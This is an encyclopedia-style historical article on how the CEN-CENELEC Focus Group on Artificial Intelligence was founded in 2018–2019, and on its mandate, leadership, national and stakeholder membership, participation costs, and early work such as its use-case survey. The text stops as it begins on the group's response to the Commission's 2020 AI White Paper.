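# The CEN-CENELEC Focus Group on Artificial Intelligence: founding, mandate and membership, 2019–2020

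## European standardisation and the case for an AI group, to the end of 2018

The CEN-CENELEC Focus Group on Artificial Intelligence was a temporary body in which European experts worked out which AI standards Europe needed. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set it up around the start of 2019. It delivered a road map in September 2020, and a permanent committee, JTC 21, replaced it the following year.

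### How Europe makes a standard

A standard is an agreed technical document, such as a test method, a vocabulary or a procedure for managing a risk. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Three organisations adopt European standards. CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, covers most fields, CENELEC covers electrical engineering, and ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, covers telecommunications. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) describes CEN and CENELEC as based on national representation and ETSI as based on direct participation. A company can therefore join ETSI in its own name, but it normally goes through its country's standards body to influence a CEN or CENELEC standard.

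According to CEN-CENELEC's *Work Programme 2019*, those bodies came from 34 countries at the end of 2018: the 28 states then in the EU, plus Iceland, Norway, Switzerland, Serbia, Turkey and what is now North Macedonia. Denmark has one body, DS, for both organisations, while Germany has DIN for CEN and DKE for CENELEC.

Countries are represented in standardisation through the delegation principle. *KI-Normung und -Standardisierung auf nationaler, europäischer und internationaler Ebene* (Gabler, 2019) describes the German version. An expert joins a national committee, which acts as a "mirror committee" for one or more groups abroad. The mirror committee debates those groups' drafts and settles a German position. It then sends delegates to the plenary meetings to speak for the country, and experts to the working groups, where the drafting happens. Members who never travel still have a say because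 they help settle the national position. The EU legislators noted that, for small firms, taking part at home costs less and involves no language barrier.

CEN and CENELEC each have a Technical Board (BT) that creates, supervises and closes technical groups. A subject like AI falls within the remit of both organisations, so both boards must be involved. The boards meet both separately and together. ANEC's *List of meetings 2019*, a calendar kept by the European consumer association for standardisation, lists the 163rd meeting of the CENELEC board, the 88th of the CEN board and a common session between the two.

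When a committee finishes a draft, the national bodies put it out for public comment in their own countries, submit their comments and then vote. If the draft is approved, every member publishes the text as a national standard and withdraws any national standard that conflicts with it. One vote can therefore replace up to 34 national documents. Small countries have few purely national standards left. *Standardization Opportunities in Luxembourg* (2018), a presentation by the country's standards body, ILNAS, reports a catalogue of 61 national standards and 60,201 European ones.

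### Harmonised standards and who gets a say

Some European standards carry legal weight, and Regulation 1025/2012 governs them. Its consolidated text (European Union, 2024) defines a harmonised standard as a European standard adopted at the Commission's request for the application of EU harmonisation legislation. That legislation, on toys or machinery for example, sets broad "essential requirements", and the harmonised standard supplies the technical detail. Once the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a manufacturer who follows it is presumed to conform with the requirements it covers. The manufacturer may prove compliance another way, but that is usually slower and less certain.

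Harmonised standards bring private committees close to the making of law. In its 2016 *James Elliott* ruling, the European Court of Justice treated these standards as part of EU law. ANEC (2018) reported a discussion of the consequences in October 2018, when the Commission was having to examine candidate standards more closely before citing them.

The same regulation obliges the European organisations to encourage and facilitate the participation of small firms, consumers, workers and environmental groups. Four European associations receive EU money for this: ANEC for consumers, ECOS for the environment, ETUC for workers and SBS for small businesses. But the preamble states that the duty to facilitate participation brings no voting rights unless the European organisations' own rules grant them, and CEN-CENELEC stressed in its work programme that members still form opinions and decide votes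 in the national bodies. ECOS (2025), responding to a planned revision of the regulation, cited an official evaluation that found better delivery of standards for EU policy but continuing problems with speed and balanced participation.

These legal duties, however, apply only within the European system and do not bind ISO and IEC, the two global organisations based in Geneva. This mattered for AI because most of the formal work on AI standards was about to happen at ISO and IEC.

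### Priority for international work

Europe generally does not write its own standard where a global one will do. The Vienna Agreement of 1991 between CEN and ISO puts that preference into practice, as does the Frankfurt Agreement between CENELEC and IEC, which followed earlier agreements signed in Lugano in 1991 and Dresden in 1996. ISO and CEN amended the Vienna Agreement in 2001, according to *Cooperation between the international and European standards organizations*, an overview by KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation.

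In both cases the partners plan new projects jointly and can vote in parallel, so that one text becomes an international and a European standard at the same time. Such a standard carries both labels, as does EN ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots. By December 2018 more than 72% of CENELEC's standards were identical to IEC ones, and another 6% were based on them.

CEN-CENELEC explain, however, that under the Vienna Agreement cooperation with ISO takes priority only "wherever appropriate", provided that the international standards meet European legislative and market requirements and that global players outside Europe also apply them. Anyone who wanted separate European work on AI had to argue that international standards would not meet those European requirements.

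### 2017 and 2018

ISO and IEC run a joint committee for information technology, JTC 1. In November 2017 it created a subcommittee for artificial intelligence, SC 42, with the American National Standards Institute as its secretariat. The subcommittee held its first plenary in Beijing on 18–20 April 2018, with 87 delegates from 17 countries, according to ILNAS. The delegates set up a working group for two projects already approved, one on AI concepts and terminology and one on a framework for systems that use machine learning. They also started three study groups, including one on trustworthiness, under an Irish convenor, that was to look at transparency, robustness, privacy and sources of bias. These topics made up much of what Europeans would soon discuss under the name of trustworthiness.

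However, ISO's Technical Management Board, which oversees ISO's committees, had excluded "societal concerns" from SC 42's programme. The delegates in Beijing accepted that the phrase was very broad and partly outside their remit, but asked for the exclusion to be lifted. They cited algorithmic bias, designing human safety into algorithms and eavesdropping by AI as examples of such concerns. At the end of May they were still waiting for an answer.

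On 25 April 2018, five days after the Beijing meeting closed, the European Commission published its strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (COM(2018) 237). It aimed for €20 billion of public and private investment in AI over the three years to 2020, preparation for social and economic change, and an ethical and legal framework. Standards were a small part of it. StandICT.eu, an EU-funded project that helps European experts take part in standards work, recounts in *Artificial Intelligence as a competitive advantage for EU industries* that the Commission saw a "solid basis of standards" already in place for AI-enabled devices under EU laws on machinery, radio equipment, medical devices and toys. The Commission also wanted further safety standards and support for the work in both EU and international organisations. StandICT.eu read this as recognition of standardisation, though it was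 hardly a request for a new European committee.

CEN and CENELEC took up the subject themselves with a one-day stakeholder workshop in Brussels on 18 September 2018, "Trustworthy AI – building a framework with standardization". The notice in CORDIS's *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2018) gave two reasons for European work: avoiding fragmentation of the digital single market and keeping the approach to AI centred on people. It also promised a road map for AI standardisation, whereas StandICT.eu's *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* said only that participants would lay the base for one. The organisers wanted to define what makes an AI system trustworthy and then find where standards could help, through requirement frameworks, qualification criteria, benchmarks and baselines. They chose two settings, the consumer's smart environment and industrial manufacturing. According to Digital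 Watch's *Stakeholder Workshop* (2018), the event was open to industry, AI suppliers, consumers, policy makers and standards bodies.

The workshop's recommendations are hard to establish. CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have published a report of it, and the one first-hand account is a paragraph in the newsletter of ANEC, the consumer association. ANEC's deputy secretary-general, Chiara Giovannini, joined a discussion on how standards could help build desired characteristics into AI systems. ANEC wanted an open and inclusive forum, with the broadest possible consensus, so that consumers could trust the resulting standards, but this was one participant's request and not a finding of the meeting. The Focus Group produced the promised road map two years later. The workshop seems likely to have led to the group, though the evidence is limited to the sequence of events and the shared aim of a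 road map.

Two days after the workshop, the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence met in the same city. The Commission had appointed this panel of academics, companies and civil society organisations in June 2018 to write ethics guidelines and, separately, recommendations on policy and investment. The European Commission's *Outcomes of the AI HLEG Workshop of 20 September 2018* (2018) lists trusted AI, transparency and accountability among the subjects of the break-out sessions. By that autumn, two sets of people in Brussels were trying to define trustworthy AI, one to produce principles and the other to prepare technical standards. They would have to talk to each other to turn the principles into requirements that engineers could test.

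### The argument for a European group

The strongest argument was legal. Only a European standard can be a harmonised standard, so a text from SC 42 gives no presumption of conformity until a European organisation adopts it. Someone in CEN and CENELEC would have to check the international drafts against European law and identify what was missing. In 2018 this argument was about the future, since the EU had no general law on AI and the work programme for 2019 listed only one Commission request under "Digital society", for radio equipment.

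For much of 2018, Europeans could fairly object that SC 42, the international committee, was barred from working on societal concerns, which mattered most to the Commission and its expert group. That objection no longer held by June 2019, when Gabler listed a technical report on ethical and societal concerns among SC 42's projects. From then on, the case for a European AI group had to rest on whether SC 42 would deal with ethics in a way that fitted European law.

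A European group could also bring in countries and interests missing from SC 42. StandICT.eu counted 18 members in the committee, ten of them from CEN and CENELEC countries. The other 24 of the 34 CEN and CENELEC countries were not members, although each would have to publish whatever Europe later adopted. The committee's first list of outside partners included the engineers' association IEEE, the Partnership on AI and the Cloud Security Alliance, but no consumer group or trade union. But Europeans were a majority of the members, and a German and a Briton were editing the first two standards, so there is little support for the idea that Europe needed its own group because others had excluded it.

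### The argument against

Like SC 42, IEEE, ETSI and the telecommunications agency ITU-T were developing AI standards. *A Landscape Analysis of Standardisation in the Field of Artificial Intelligence* compares these three with ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC, and treats CEN-CENELEC as the newcomer of the five. Another group risked producing a second vocabulary or risk method, which companies selling worldwide would have had to reconcile with the first. The Vienna and Frankfurt agreements exist to prevent such duplication.

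The Commission's Rolling Plan for ICT Standardisation is a regularly updated list of the standards work that EU policy calls for. CEN and CENELEC cited the 2018 edition in their work programme. In the AI chapter of a later edition, *Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission asks for European requirements as an input to standards. But it also tells standards organisations to coordinate more closely, in Europe and internationally, and to avoid unnecessary duplication.

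The shortage of experts was a more practical worry. Ireland's AI mirror committee had eight members in 2018, according to NSAI's *Annual Report 2018*, and Ireland sent three experts to SC 42's meeting in Beijing that year and six to its second meeting in California. The Irish committee for information technology standards called even maintaining its existing level of engagement "a significant challenge". In Luxembourg, 290 registered experts held 753 committee registrations, or about two and a half each. Germany had more people available. DIN's AI committee had 36 active experts by May 2019, whereas such committees normally have fewer than 21. But the German delegate lists for SC 42 and its subgroups added up to more than 70 places, so the same people were sitting in several groups at once. A European group would draw on the same experts. Travel to its meetings might at least cost a small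 country less than travel to Beijing, but the country would still need someone free to attend.

The two sides were closer than this suggests, because a European group did not have to write rival standards. Bezombes (2021), writing as co-chair of the Focus Group in *AI and Cybersecurity*, described the approach eventually taken. Europe would endorse most SC 42 standards and consider its own work where safety, ethics or sovereignty required it. He also listed security, but with a question mark.

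In late 2018 CEN and CENELEC also had a recent model to copy, the focus group they had created for blockchain. A focus group is a short-term group that advises and writes no standards. The blockchain group's job was to identify specific European needs, compare them with the work of the ISO blockchain committee and encourage more European countries to join that committee. For cybersecurity and for privacy, CEN and CENELEC had recently established full joint committees, which NSAI described as a direct response to the Commission's priorities. CEN-CENELEC's work programme, with facts correct to 6 December 2018, named AI as part of the coming year's work, but none of the 44 technical bodies it listed for the digital field was devoted to AI. The Technical Boards filled this gap with a focus group, as they had for blockchain.

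## The founding decision and the mandate, December 2018 to spring 2019

The Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC most likely decided to create the Focus Group in December 2018. The group first met in Copenhagen in April 2019. Published accounts give different dates for its start, partly because words like "established" and "launched" can refer to either event.

### Decision and first meeting

The December date comes from the European Commission, which wrote in its Rolling Plan that the group was "established in December 2018". The same text describes the start of JTC 21 in June 2021, so the Commission was writing several years after the founding and could easily have misdated it by a month or two.

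*ICT Standards and ongoing work at international level in the AI field* (Ziegler, 2019), a survey of AI standards work for the StandICT.eu project, supports this account and was written closer to the time. It reports that by the end of 2018 CEN and CENELEC had decided on a focus group for AI but had not yet named it, and that they would launch it in 2019.

The survey's revision history helps to date the decision. Ziegler had a consolidated version, complete for all the standards organisations, on 16 December 2018. The log of later changes runs to 25 June 2019 and lists new chapters, updated IEEE entries and a gap analysis, but nothing about CEN-CENELEC. The final version still announces the launch as a future event, although the group had met two months earlier. That sentence therefore probably dates from the December version, in which case the boards had decided by the middle of that month.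 CEN-CENELEC's work programme, current to 6 December, listed no AI body. The boards may have decided between 6 and 16 December, though the programme could also have left out temporary advisory groups. CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have published the decision, so its exact date and number remain unknown.

The April meeting is better documented. Ziegler's later article, *A Landscape Analysis of Standardisation in the Field of Artificial Intelligence*, dates the kick-off to April 2019. CEN-CENELEC's web page on AI gives the same month and places the meeting in Copenhagen. It dates the group's creation to the "beginning" of 2019, which is compatible with a decision in December, because a group approved late in the year would hardly have existed in practice until January. Bezombes, the co-chair, wrote "launched in 2019", which also fits a December decision if the launch means the first meeting.

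Two other dates given for the founding are wrong. Computable, a Dutch trade publication for the IT industry, reported that the group was founded in May, but it had already met by then. The reporter may have mistaken the date of an announcement for the founding date. Some later academic writing gives 2020, but Ziegler's article, which a journal accepted on 4 January 2020, already mentions the April 2019 meeting. This error may come from the road map, which dates from 2020.

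### What a focus group could do

CEN and CENELEC set out the rules for their technical groups in Part 2 of their Internal Regulations. The closest current guide to a body like the Focus Group is CEN-CENELEC's *CEN and/or CENELEC Advisory and Coordination Groups*, which covers what the two organisations now call a Strategic Advisory Group. This type of group closely resembles the AI Focus Group, but the limits in force in 2018 may have differed from the current ones.

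Under the current procedure, a member of CEN or CENELEC proposes a focus group by e-mailing the organisations' joint management centre a title, a scope and draft terms of reference. The Technical Boards decide whether to create the group and for how long, up to two years. The group then advises the boards on how to handle a new subject. Wherever possible, it also assesses the work under way at ISO and IEC for European aspects and needs. It may not set up sub-groups or develop "standardization deliverables", a term that covers technical reports and specifications as well as full standards.

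The AI group seems to have outlasted a two-year limit. Two years from December 2018 would have ended in December 2020, three months after the road map came out, but Bezombes was still presenting the group's transition to a permanent committee in 2021. Either the limit was different at the time, or the boards counted from the first meeting or granted an extension.

According to Ziegler's survey, working groups typically aim to produce standards, while study groups and focus groups explore a field and may eventually lead to a working group. By 2019, SC 42 had turned the three study groups it started in Beijing into working groups on trustworthiness, use cases and computational approaches. ITU-T had two AI focus groups, one for health and one for machine learning in networks, which were to deliver reports and specifications but not standards. An expert who joined the European group in 2019 could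 reasonably expect a permanent committee to follow, though the boards could still decide against one.

### The tasks

CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have published the group's terms of reference either. The evidence for the group's tasks comes from Ziegler's article, the Dutch press report, the Commission's later account and the documents of JTC 21, which took over much of the programme. Only some of this evidence is direct, and the rest has to be inferred from JTC 21.

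According to Computable, which gives the fullest early description, the group's first task was to identify which standards Europe in particular needed for AI applications to work safely, reliably and within ethical limits. Its members expected these standards to help developers make the right trade-offs during design and to help them test and demonstrate a system's reliability. Companies could also use the standards to show what they had done to increase transparency and reduce risk and bias.

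It was difficult to decide what counts as European, because a method for testing whether a neural network is robust works the same way in Paris and in Seoul. CEN-CENELEC's *Business Plan for JTC 21* (2022) later listed where the committee expected European differences to arise, including the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, the Commission's proposal for an AI law, the ethics framework of the High-Level Expert Group and existing legislation such as the General Data Protection Regulation. The Commission did not propose the AI law until April 2021, so in spring 2019 the Focus Group relied heavily on the expert group's ethics guidelines, published in the same month as the Copenhagen meeting. Computable called them important input for the standards.

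Part of the mapping already existed. At the end of 2018, by Ziegler's count, IEEE had 11 working groups on AI, each writing one standard, and ISO and IEC were developing ten. Only two AI-related standards had been published anywhere. About half of all the activities were meant to produce studies and technical reports rather than standards. The organisations' work overlapped little, and even when two of them worked on the same theme, they were doing different things. In May 2019 Ziegler added a gap analysis based on the expert group's guidelines, with one matrix for ethical AI and another for robust AI. So within weeks of the focus group's first meeting, Ziegler had produced a rough version of the comparison the group was supposed to make. But this was a consultant's analysis and bound nobody, and the boards needed something that the national standards bodies had discussed and could accept.

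The second task was the road map, which, according to *A Landscape Analysis*, the group aimed to develop with other stakeholders by 2020. Computable reported that it would contain an action plan for implementing measures and later arriving at European standards. The road map would therefore go further than an inventory like Ziegler's, because an action plan has to set priorities as well as list what exists.

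The group was also to find the existing CEN and CENELEC committees whose work AI would affect. AI is usually built into another product, such as a medical scanner, a train or a factory controller, and each of these already has a committee that writes its safety standards. If those committees all dealt with machine learning separately, Europe could end up with many incompatible approaches. The best evidence for the size of the job is indirect and comes from the business plan, in which CEN-CENELEC gave JTC 21 an advisory role towards other committees. It named 19 bodies for JTC 21 to guide, including those for medical electrical equipment, industrial process control, health informatics, railways, intelligent transport systems and cybersecurity. The plan also recommended estimating the resources these contacts would need, which suggests that nobody had yet done so by March 2022.

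The Focus Group also had to follow two international bodies, SC 42 and SEG 10. SEG 10 was an IEC group that evaluated the need for standards on ethics in autonomous and AI applications. CEN-CENELEC used similar terms for the Focus Group's successor, JTC 21, writing that they "support the activities" of both bodies by establishing it. Under its business plan, JTC 21 is to mirror the work of other standards organisations where that makes sense, avoid duplicating it, and keep information flowing between the international and European levels. The Focus Group was temporary and wrote no standards, so following SC 42 chiefly meant reading its drafts, comparing them with European needs and reporting back.

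According to the European Commission, JTC 21 also encouraged more Europeans to take part in ISO and IEC committees, as the earlier blockchain focus group had done in its own field. Ziegler found 15 Europeans chairing AI groups in the various standards organisations at the end of 2018, more than all other countries put together, but none came from eastern or south-eastern Europe. Ziegler could not count the ordinary members, because only insiders can see the membership lists, so the number of chairs may overstate European involvement. European participation lacked geographic breadth, and a European group in which all 34 national bodies could have a place was a sensible way to try to widen it.

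The group was also to act as the interface with the Commission. Officials planning AI policy needed to know which standards they could rely on, and the standards bodies needed early warning of new law. The group's successor, JTC 21, gives an idea of the practical work. The Commission lists monitoring possible changes in European legislation among the activities JTC 21 started.

Finally, the Commission reports that the group explored the possibility of a dedicated CEN-CENELEC technical committee on AI. This was slightly awkward for the members, because they were advising on whether Europe should have a permanent body for their own field, and people who volunteer to plan AI standards are likely to think such standards are needed.

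### Whether the Commission ordered the work

The group's road map names the Technical Boards as the bodies that commissioned the mapping. Computable reported that the members did it on the instructions of the European Commission, but the road map is the better authority on this, and the formal position supports it.

The edition of the Rolling Plan that describes JTC 21 lists the Commission's "first standardisation request" on AI under Regulation 1025/2012 as still planned, to be issued during 2022, so no such request can have existed in 2019. A request would also have been an odd way to set up a focus group, because it asks for standards or similar documents, which focus groups do not produce. In its own account of how the group came about, the Commission does not claim any part in founding it.

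The Dutch report was less wrong about the influences on the group. In December 2018, when the boards probably made their decision, the Commission presented a Coordinated Plan on AI that it had drawn up with the member states. A panel appointed by the Commission wrote the ethics guidelines that the group used. A journalist who heard that the group was using the Commission's guidelines to work towards standards that might one day support EU law could have concluded that the Commission was the client. There is no evidence that an official informally encouraged the boards, though one may have.

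A standardisation request sets out what the European organisations must deliver and by when, and the Commission checks the result. The Focus Group instead reported to the Technical Boards, which represent the national standards bodies. It could raise matters the Commission had not asked about, but the Commission had no obligation to act on its recommendations.

### Limits of the mandate

The group's advice did not bind the Technical Boards, which could accept a recommendation, change it or take no action. The group also could not start work on the standards it thought most urgent, and it would not have had time to complete them anyway. CEN-CENELEC estimated in the business plan that a European standard takes three to five years, and that even a workshop agreement, a faster and less formal document, takes 12 to 18 months.

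The Focus Group also had no authority over SC 42. If it wanted a change to an international draft, it had to persuade European countries to propose it through their own delegations. In 2021 Bezombes expected formal liaisons between SC 42 and the future European committee, with many people sitting on both.

The relation to ETSI was looser still, since CEN and CENELEC created the group without it. ETSI coordinates the AI work of its dozen or so technical bodies through an internal group called OCG AI. In October 2019, six months after the Copenhagen meeting, it set up another group on securing AI, to study attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems and the use of AI in defence. The Focus Group had to survey security too, but had no say in how ETSI divided up the subject. This may explain the question mark after security in Bezombes's slides, which also list "strong interactions with ETSI" as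 under consideration.

Nobody in this arrangement could impose a common vocabulary. In March 2022 CEN-CENELEC still warned that standards from different organisations might use different AI terms and concepts, and left it to JTC 21 to develop a process for aligning them.

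## Leaders, national bodies and stakeholders, 2019–2020

Germany and France led the Focus Group together. In a June 2019 presentation, Gabler lists the convenor as "DKE in VDE und DIN & AFNOR". Here "DKE in VDE und DIN" refers to a single organisation, DKE, which handles electrical standards for Germany. DKE is formally a committee of DIN, but the electrical engineers' association VDE runs it and employs its staff. AFNOR is the French national standards body.

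The French co-convenor was Patrick Bezombes, an engineer and retired general who had written the French military doctrine on the use of AI. By October 2019 he was a consultant helping the French administration with AI. In slides prepared that month for StandICT.eu, he listed five posts in standardisation: co-convenor of the Focus Group, chair of AFNOR's national AI committee, chair of a French working group on how organisations govern ethics, head of the French delegation to SC 42, and organiser of SC 42's meeting in Versailles, planned for April 2020. By February 2021 he was using the title "co-chair" for the same Focus Group role.

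These overlapping posts helped the group but left its co-convenor less detached. Bezombes knew SC 42's drafts well because he had worked on them, contributing definitions of autonomy and automation and a concept of oversight. He was also the editor and main author of a French text on ethics governance, which France was about to propose as an international standard. So he was helping to judge where Europe needed its own standards while promoting a French one on a closely related subject. This was hard to avoid because so few experts were available.

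Gabler names the organisations that led the group but no individuals, and Bezombes does not name his German counterpart. Neither identifies the secretariat, which in a standards committee circulates documents and arranges meetings. The group first met in Copenhagen, and the Danish body, DS, holds the secretariat of JTC 21, according to CEN-CENELEC's *CEN and CENELEC launched a new Joint TC on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). But JTC 21 was a new committee, so its secretariat is not evidence of who ran the Focus Group's secretariat.

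### Size and make-up

The Focus Group had over 70 experts in June 2020 and over 80 in September 2020, when it delivered the road map. Descriptions of its members mention companies, consumers, trade unionists, researchers, conformity assessment bodies (which test and certify products), member states and other societal stakeholders.

CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have published a list of the members. Without one, it's impossible to say what share came from industry or trade unions, how many each country sent, or how many of the 80 regularly took part.

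The categories are also hard to apply to individuals. Bezombes was a self-described consultant who worked for the French administration and joined the group through a national standards body, so he could count as business or as a member state. The term "member states" is ambiguous too. It could mean government officials, but Computable reported that the group was inviting member states to contribute and told Dutch readers to do so through a committee of NEN, the Dutch standards body, which any interested party could join.

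There is direct evidence of participation from only four countries: Germany, France, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Denmark probably took part too, since the first meeting was held there. Hallensleben (2025) put the Focus Group's successor, JTC 21, at about 200 experts from about 25 countries in May 2025, with roughly 1,000 or more others working at national level. The Focus Group was smaller, at 80 people, so it probably did not cover all 34 CEN and CENELEC countries either.

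### How an expert got in

German experts who wanted to influence the Focus Group first joined NA 043-01-42, DIN's committee on AI. According to Gabler, this was the German mirror committee for both SC 42 and the Focus Group, and it could also propose new subjects for standards at any level. DIN therefore did not need a new committee for the European work.

The committee's 36 active experts came from business, research, occupational safety, public authorities, consumer protection and what DIN calls the application of standards. Gabler does not say how many came from each. The presentation's count of German delegates covers SC 42 and its subgroups but not the Focus Group, so the number of Germans in the group is unknown, even though Germany co-led it.

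DIN had a duty to keep this route open. In a 1975 contract, the federal government recognised DIN as the national standards organisation, and DIN promised fair procedures that would let less powerful parties take part. A consumer group could rely on that promise to be admitted, but it would still have to find someone with time to attend.

The Dutch route was similar but newer. NEN created its AI committee in February 2019, two months before the Focus Group met in Copenhagen, according to *Focusgroep werkt aan Europese standaarden voor AI en big data*, an article on the Dutch healthcare news site Skipr. The committee was a member of the Focus Group on behalf of the Netherlands. SC 42 had existed for over a year by then and would have been reason enough to create the committee, so the timing doesn't show that NEN did so because of the European group.

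NEN also advertised through Skipr and Computable, trade publications for healthcare and IT, where anyone who wanted to influence European standards on AI and big data was invited to join the Dutch committee. The invitation therefore reached people who would use or build AI systems, not only those already involved in standards. This is fairly good evidence that the Dutch route was open in practice, at least to people who read the trade press.

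One small firm in the group was Emilia Tantar's Black Swan LUX, from Luxembourg. The company left the University of Luxembourg in 2015 to do research and development in AI, and Tantar began working on standards in 2018. Tantar (2023) lists Luxembourg's mirror committee under the firm's national work and the Focus Group, in 2020 and 2021, under its European work. She evidently joined some months after the group started, so membership was still open after the first meeting. She had a commercial reason to take part, since she hoped that clear specifications for assessing AI systems would reduce her firm's costs.

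### European associations

Some interests could also take part through the European associations that the EU funds to represent them. The clearest case is the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which announced in a newsletter of 28 May 2020 that its standardisation project was joining the Focus Group (ETUC, 2020). By then the group had been meeting for 13 months and was about four months from delivering its road map. Trade unionists may have taken part earlier through their national bodies, but much of the work was probably done by the time ETUC joined.

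The same newsletter gives an example, from a different committee, of how an association can influence a standard without a vote. Eva Nilsson of the Swedish union confederation LO, who was ETUC's expert on a standard for patient involvement in healthcare, credited ETUC with ensuring that the text provided for staff time and continuous training. This is ETUC's own account, but the changes are specific enough to suggest that a persistent expert can alter a draft.

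ANEC, the consumer association, at least followed the group. ANEC's *Meetings & events of interest 2019* (2019) lists the Focus Group's fourth web meeting, on 2 September 2019, but not the first meeting in Copenhagen. The listing does not prove that anyone from ANEC attended. According to ANEC's *Ongoing and past projects*, a page written after JTC 21 began, ANEC may put a representative on any CEN-CENELEC committee or working group and express an opinion on the adoption of standards. If that rule already applied in 2019, ANEC was entitled to ask for a place in the Focus Group.

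There is less reason to think that Small Business Standards (SBS) had a seat. Its *SBS Annual Report 2019* (2024) describes work on cybersecurity, lifts, construction and protective equipment but does not mention the Focus Group. SBS appointed experts each year for their technical knowledge and awareness of small firms' problems. In 2020 it had 59 people covering roughly 200 committees and working groups. Its president reported that CEN and CENELEC had refused its request for a "right of opinion", whereas ETSI agreed at the end of 2019 to let SBS comment on final drafts.

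That refusal probably mattered less for the Focus Group than for a normal committee, because the group had no draft standards on which to give a formal opinion. An association needed someone in the discussions while the members decided which standards Europe should develop first.

### What participation cost

In Luxembourg, ILNAS registered experts in CEN and CENELEC committees for free, Silicon Luxembourg reported in 2021. The time and travel that followed were a greater burden, so Tantar's firm chose only three or four standardisation projects to work on actively.

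Bezombes gave the fullest account of the problem. In October 2019 he wrote that support for AI standardisation was growing, but that people still saw the work as slow, uncertain and demanding in money and staff. This made attendance at international meetings hard to fund, and he called travel and accommodation a continuous struggle. StandICT.eu, co-funded by the EU's Horizon 2020 research programme, gave him support that let him take part fully and follow up on his contributions. He wrote that he would not have done it without StandICT.

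Bezombes's account calls for some care because he wrote it for the project that had funded him, which was using his words as a testimonial. His examples of what he had contributed also come from SC 42 and the French ethics group, so the money may have paid for trips to SC 42's meetings and not to the Focus Group's. Even so, it is plausible that he needed the EU money and that it helped keep him in standardisation. A consultant has no employer to pay for a week abroad, and he would have been less useful as co-convenor if he couldn't afford to follow the international work.

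The Focus Group saved some travel by meeting online. It held its fourth web meeting within five months of Copenhagen, well before the pandemic made such meetings normal. But online meetings still took up working hours, and the associations had many meetings to choose from. ANEC's calendar lists about 50 entries on digital subjects alone between January and October 2019, including biometrics, smart meters and the security of connected products.

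Public money paid for much of the associations' work. ETUC's standardisation project had a budget of €363,885 in 2019, with support from the Commission and the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), according to an evaluation by ETUC (2020). That budget had to cover every subject on which the unions followed standards, not only AI. ANEC received 95% of its funding from the EU and the rest from EFTA (Giovannini, 2023). A large technology company can pay several employees to work on AI standards for years, and an association with a budget of this size could not match that across all its subjects.

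### The dispute over who is represented

Critics of European standardisation argue that industry dominates it, even though it is formally open. Their complaints about AI mostly concern JTC 21, which writes standards meant to support the EU's AI Act, rather than the Focus Group. The most detailed came from Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation that complained to the European Ombudsman in 2025. It called AI standard-setting "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients and introduce rules on balance like those for its own expert groups.

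The organisation had earlier asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts. The Commission's digital department, DG CONNECT, answered that it held no documents showing them. The Commission repeated this in its reply to the Ombudsman, even though seven of its officials were registered as observers in the committee. So as late as 2025, the Commission could not supply the figures needed to test the charge of dominance. Outsiders face the same difficulty in assessing the Focus Group.

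Trade unions and small firms have made related complaints. ETUC (2024) said that national standards bodies often call the system "open and inclusive", disputed this for several countries, and reported that Belgian unions had written to their economics minister. This criticism is relevant to the Focus Group because experts joined it mainly through national bodies. If a union could not get into its national committee, only ETUC could represent it in the Focus Group, and ETUC did not join until May 2020.

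The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *AI Standardisation Request* called for more experts from small firms in AI standardisation and supported an "inclusiveness fund" to appoint and pay for them. The idea for the fund came from a group that CEN and CENELEC had set up to deal with the Commission's request for AI standards, which suggests that people within the standards system also thought that allowing small firms to take part was not enough.

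The standards bodies reply that participation is broad and that members decide by consensus. According to a 2025 presentation on JTC 21, available from the Council of the EU, organisations from more than 20 countries take part. They represent large and small businesses, researchers, consumers and NGOs, and agree on the content together. JTC 21 has also created a task group on inclusiveness, which reviews ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The newsletter keeps outsiders informed about the work. ETUC, one of the system's critics, provides the newsletter's secretariat and so helps to run the system's main effort to widen participation.

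Consensus lets a few determined members hold up a text that the majority wants, but it protects only those who are present and have time to read the drafts. The Commission told the Ombudsman that standardisation is a private, market-driven activity, in which it may check the procedure and whether standards fit the law but may not interfere with technical content. The Commission does require CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have helped small firms and societal groups take part in the work for the AI Act. This requirement did not apply to the Focus Group, because the Commission had not requested its work. There is no evidence that a few large companies controlled the group, but this cannot be ruled out from the published categories of members.

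## What the group did and how JTC 21 replaced it, July 2019 to 2021

The Focus Group delivered its road map 17 months after its first meeting. Before that, it surveyed the technical committees of CEN and CENELEC and answered a Commission consultation on AI policy. The members met in person and online, held workshops and made decisions by consensus. In standards work, consensus means that no important interest sustains opposition on a substantial point, even if the decision isn't unanimous.

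### The use-case survey

In July 2019 the group sent a form to all CEN and CENELEC technical committees asking for use cases, which are short descriptions of real or planned applications of a technology. The survey was a direct way to find the committees whose work AI would affect, since their experts knew better than AI specialists where their products might use machine learning.

Only eight of the hundreds of technical committees in CEN and CENELEC returned cases, 29 in total.

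Most committees may not have answered because they saw no AI in their field in 2019, or because their members, largely volunteers with other deadlines, put aside a form from a temporary advisory group. JTC 21 later planned to guide 19 bodies, more than twice the number of committees that answered, which gives some support to the second explanation. However, AI specialists chose those 19, and the committees among them may not have agreed that they needed help.

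The Focus Group judged SC 42's collection of more than 80 use cases to be better than its own. SC 42 had a whole working group for the subject, and the European survey had added little to the picture of how people use AI. But SC 42's collection could not replace the survey entirely, because a worldwide list of applications doesn't show which European committees will soon have to deal with AI in their own standards. JTC 21 therefore inherited much of the task of identifying those committees.

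### The answer to the White Paper

The Commission published a White Paper on AI in February 2020 and invited comments. The White Paper proposed binding requirements for high-risk AI systems, covering training data, record-keeping, information for users, robustness and accuracy, and human oversight. Providers would have to show that they met these requirements before putting a system on the market. Harmonised standards could supply the technical detail, as in other EU product law.

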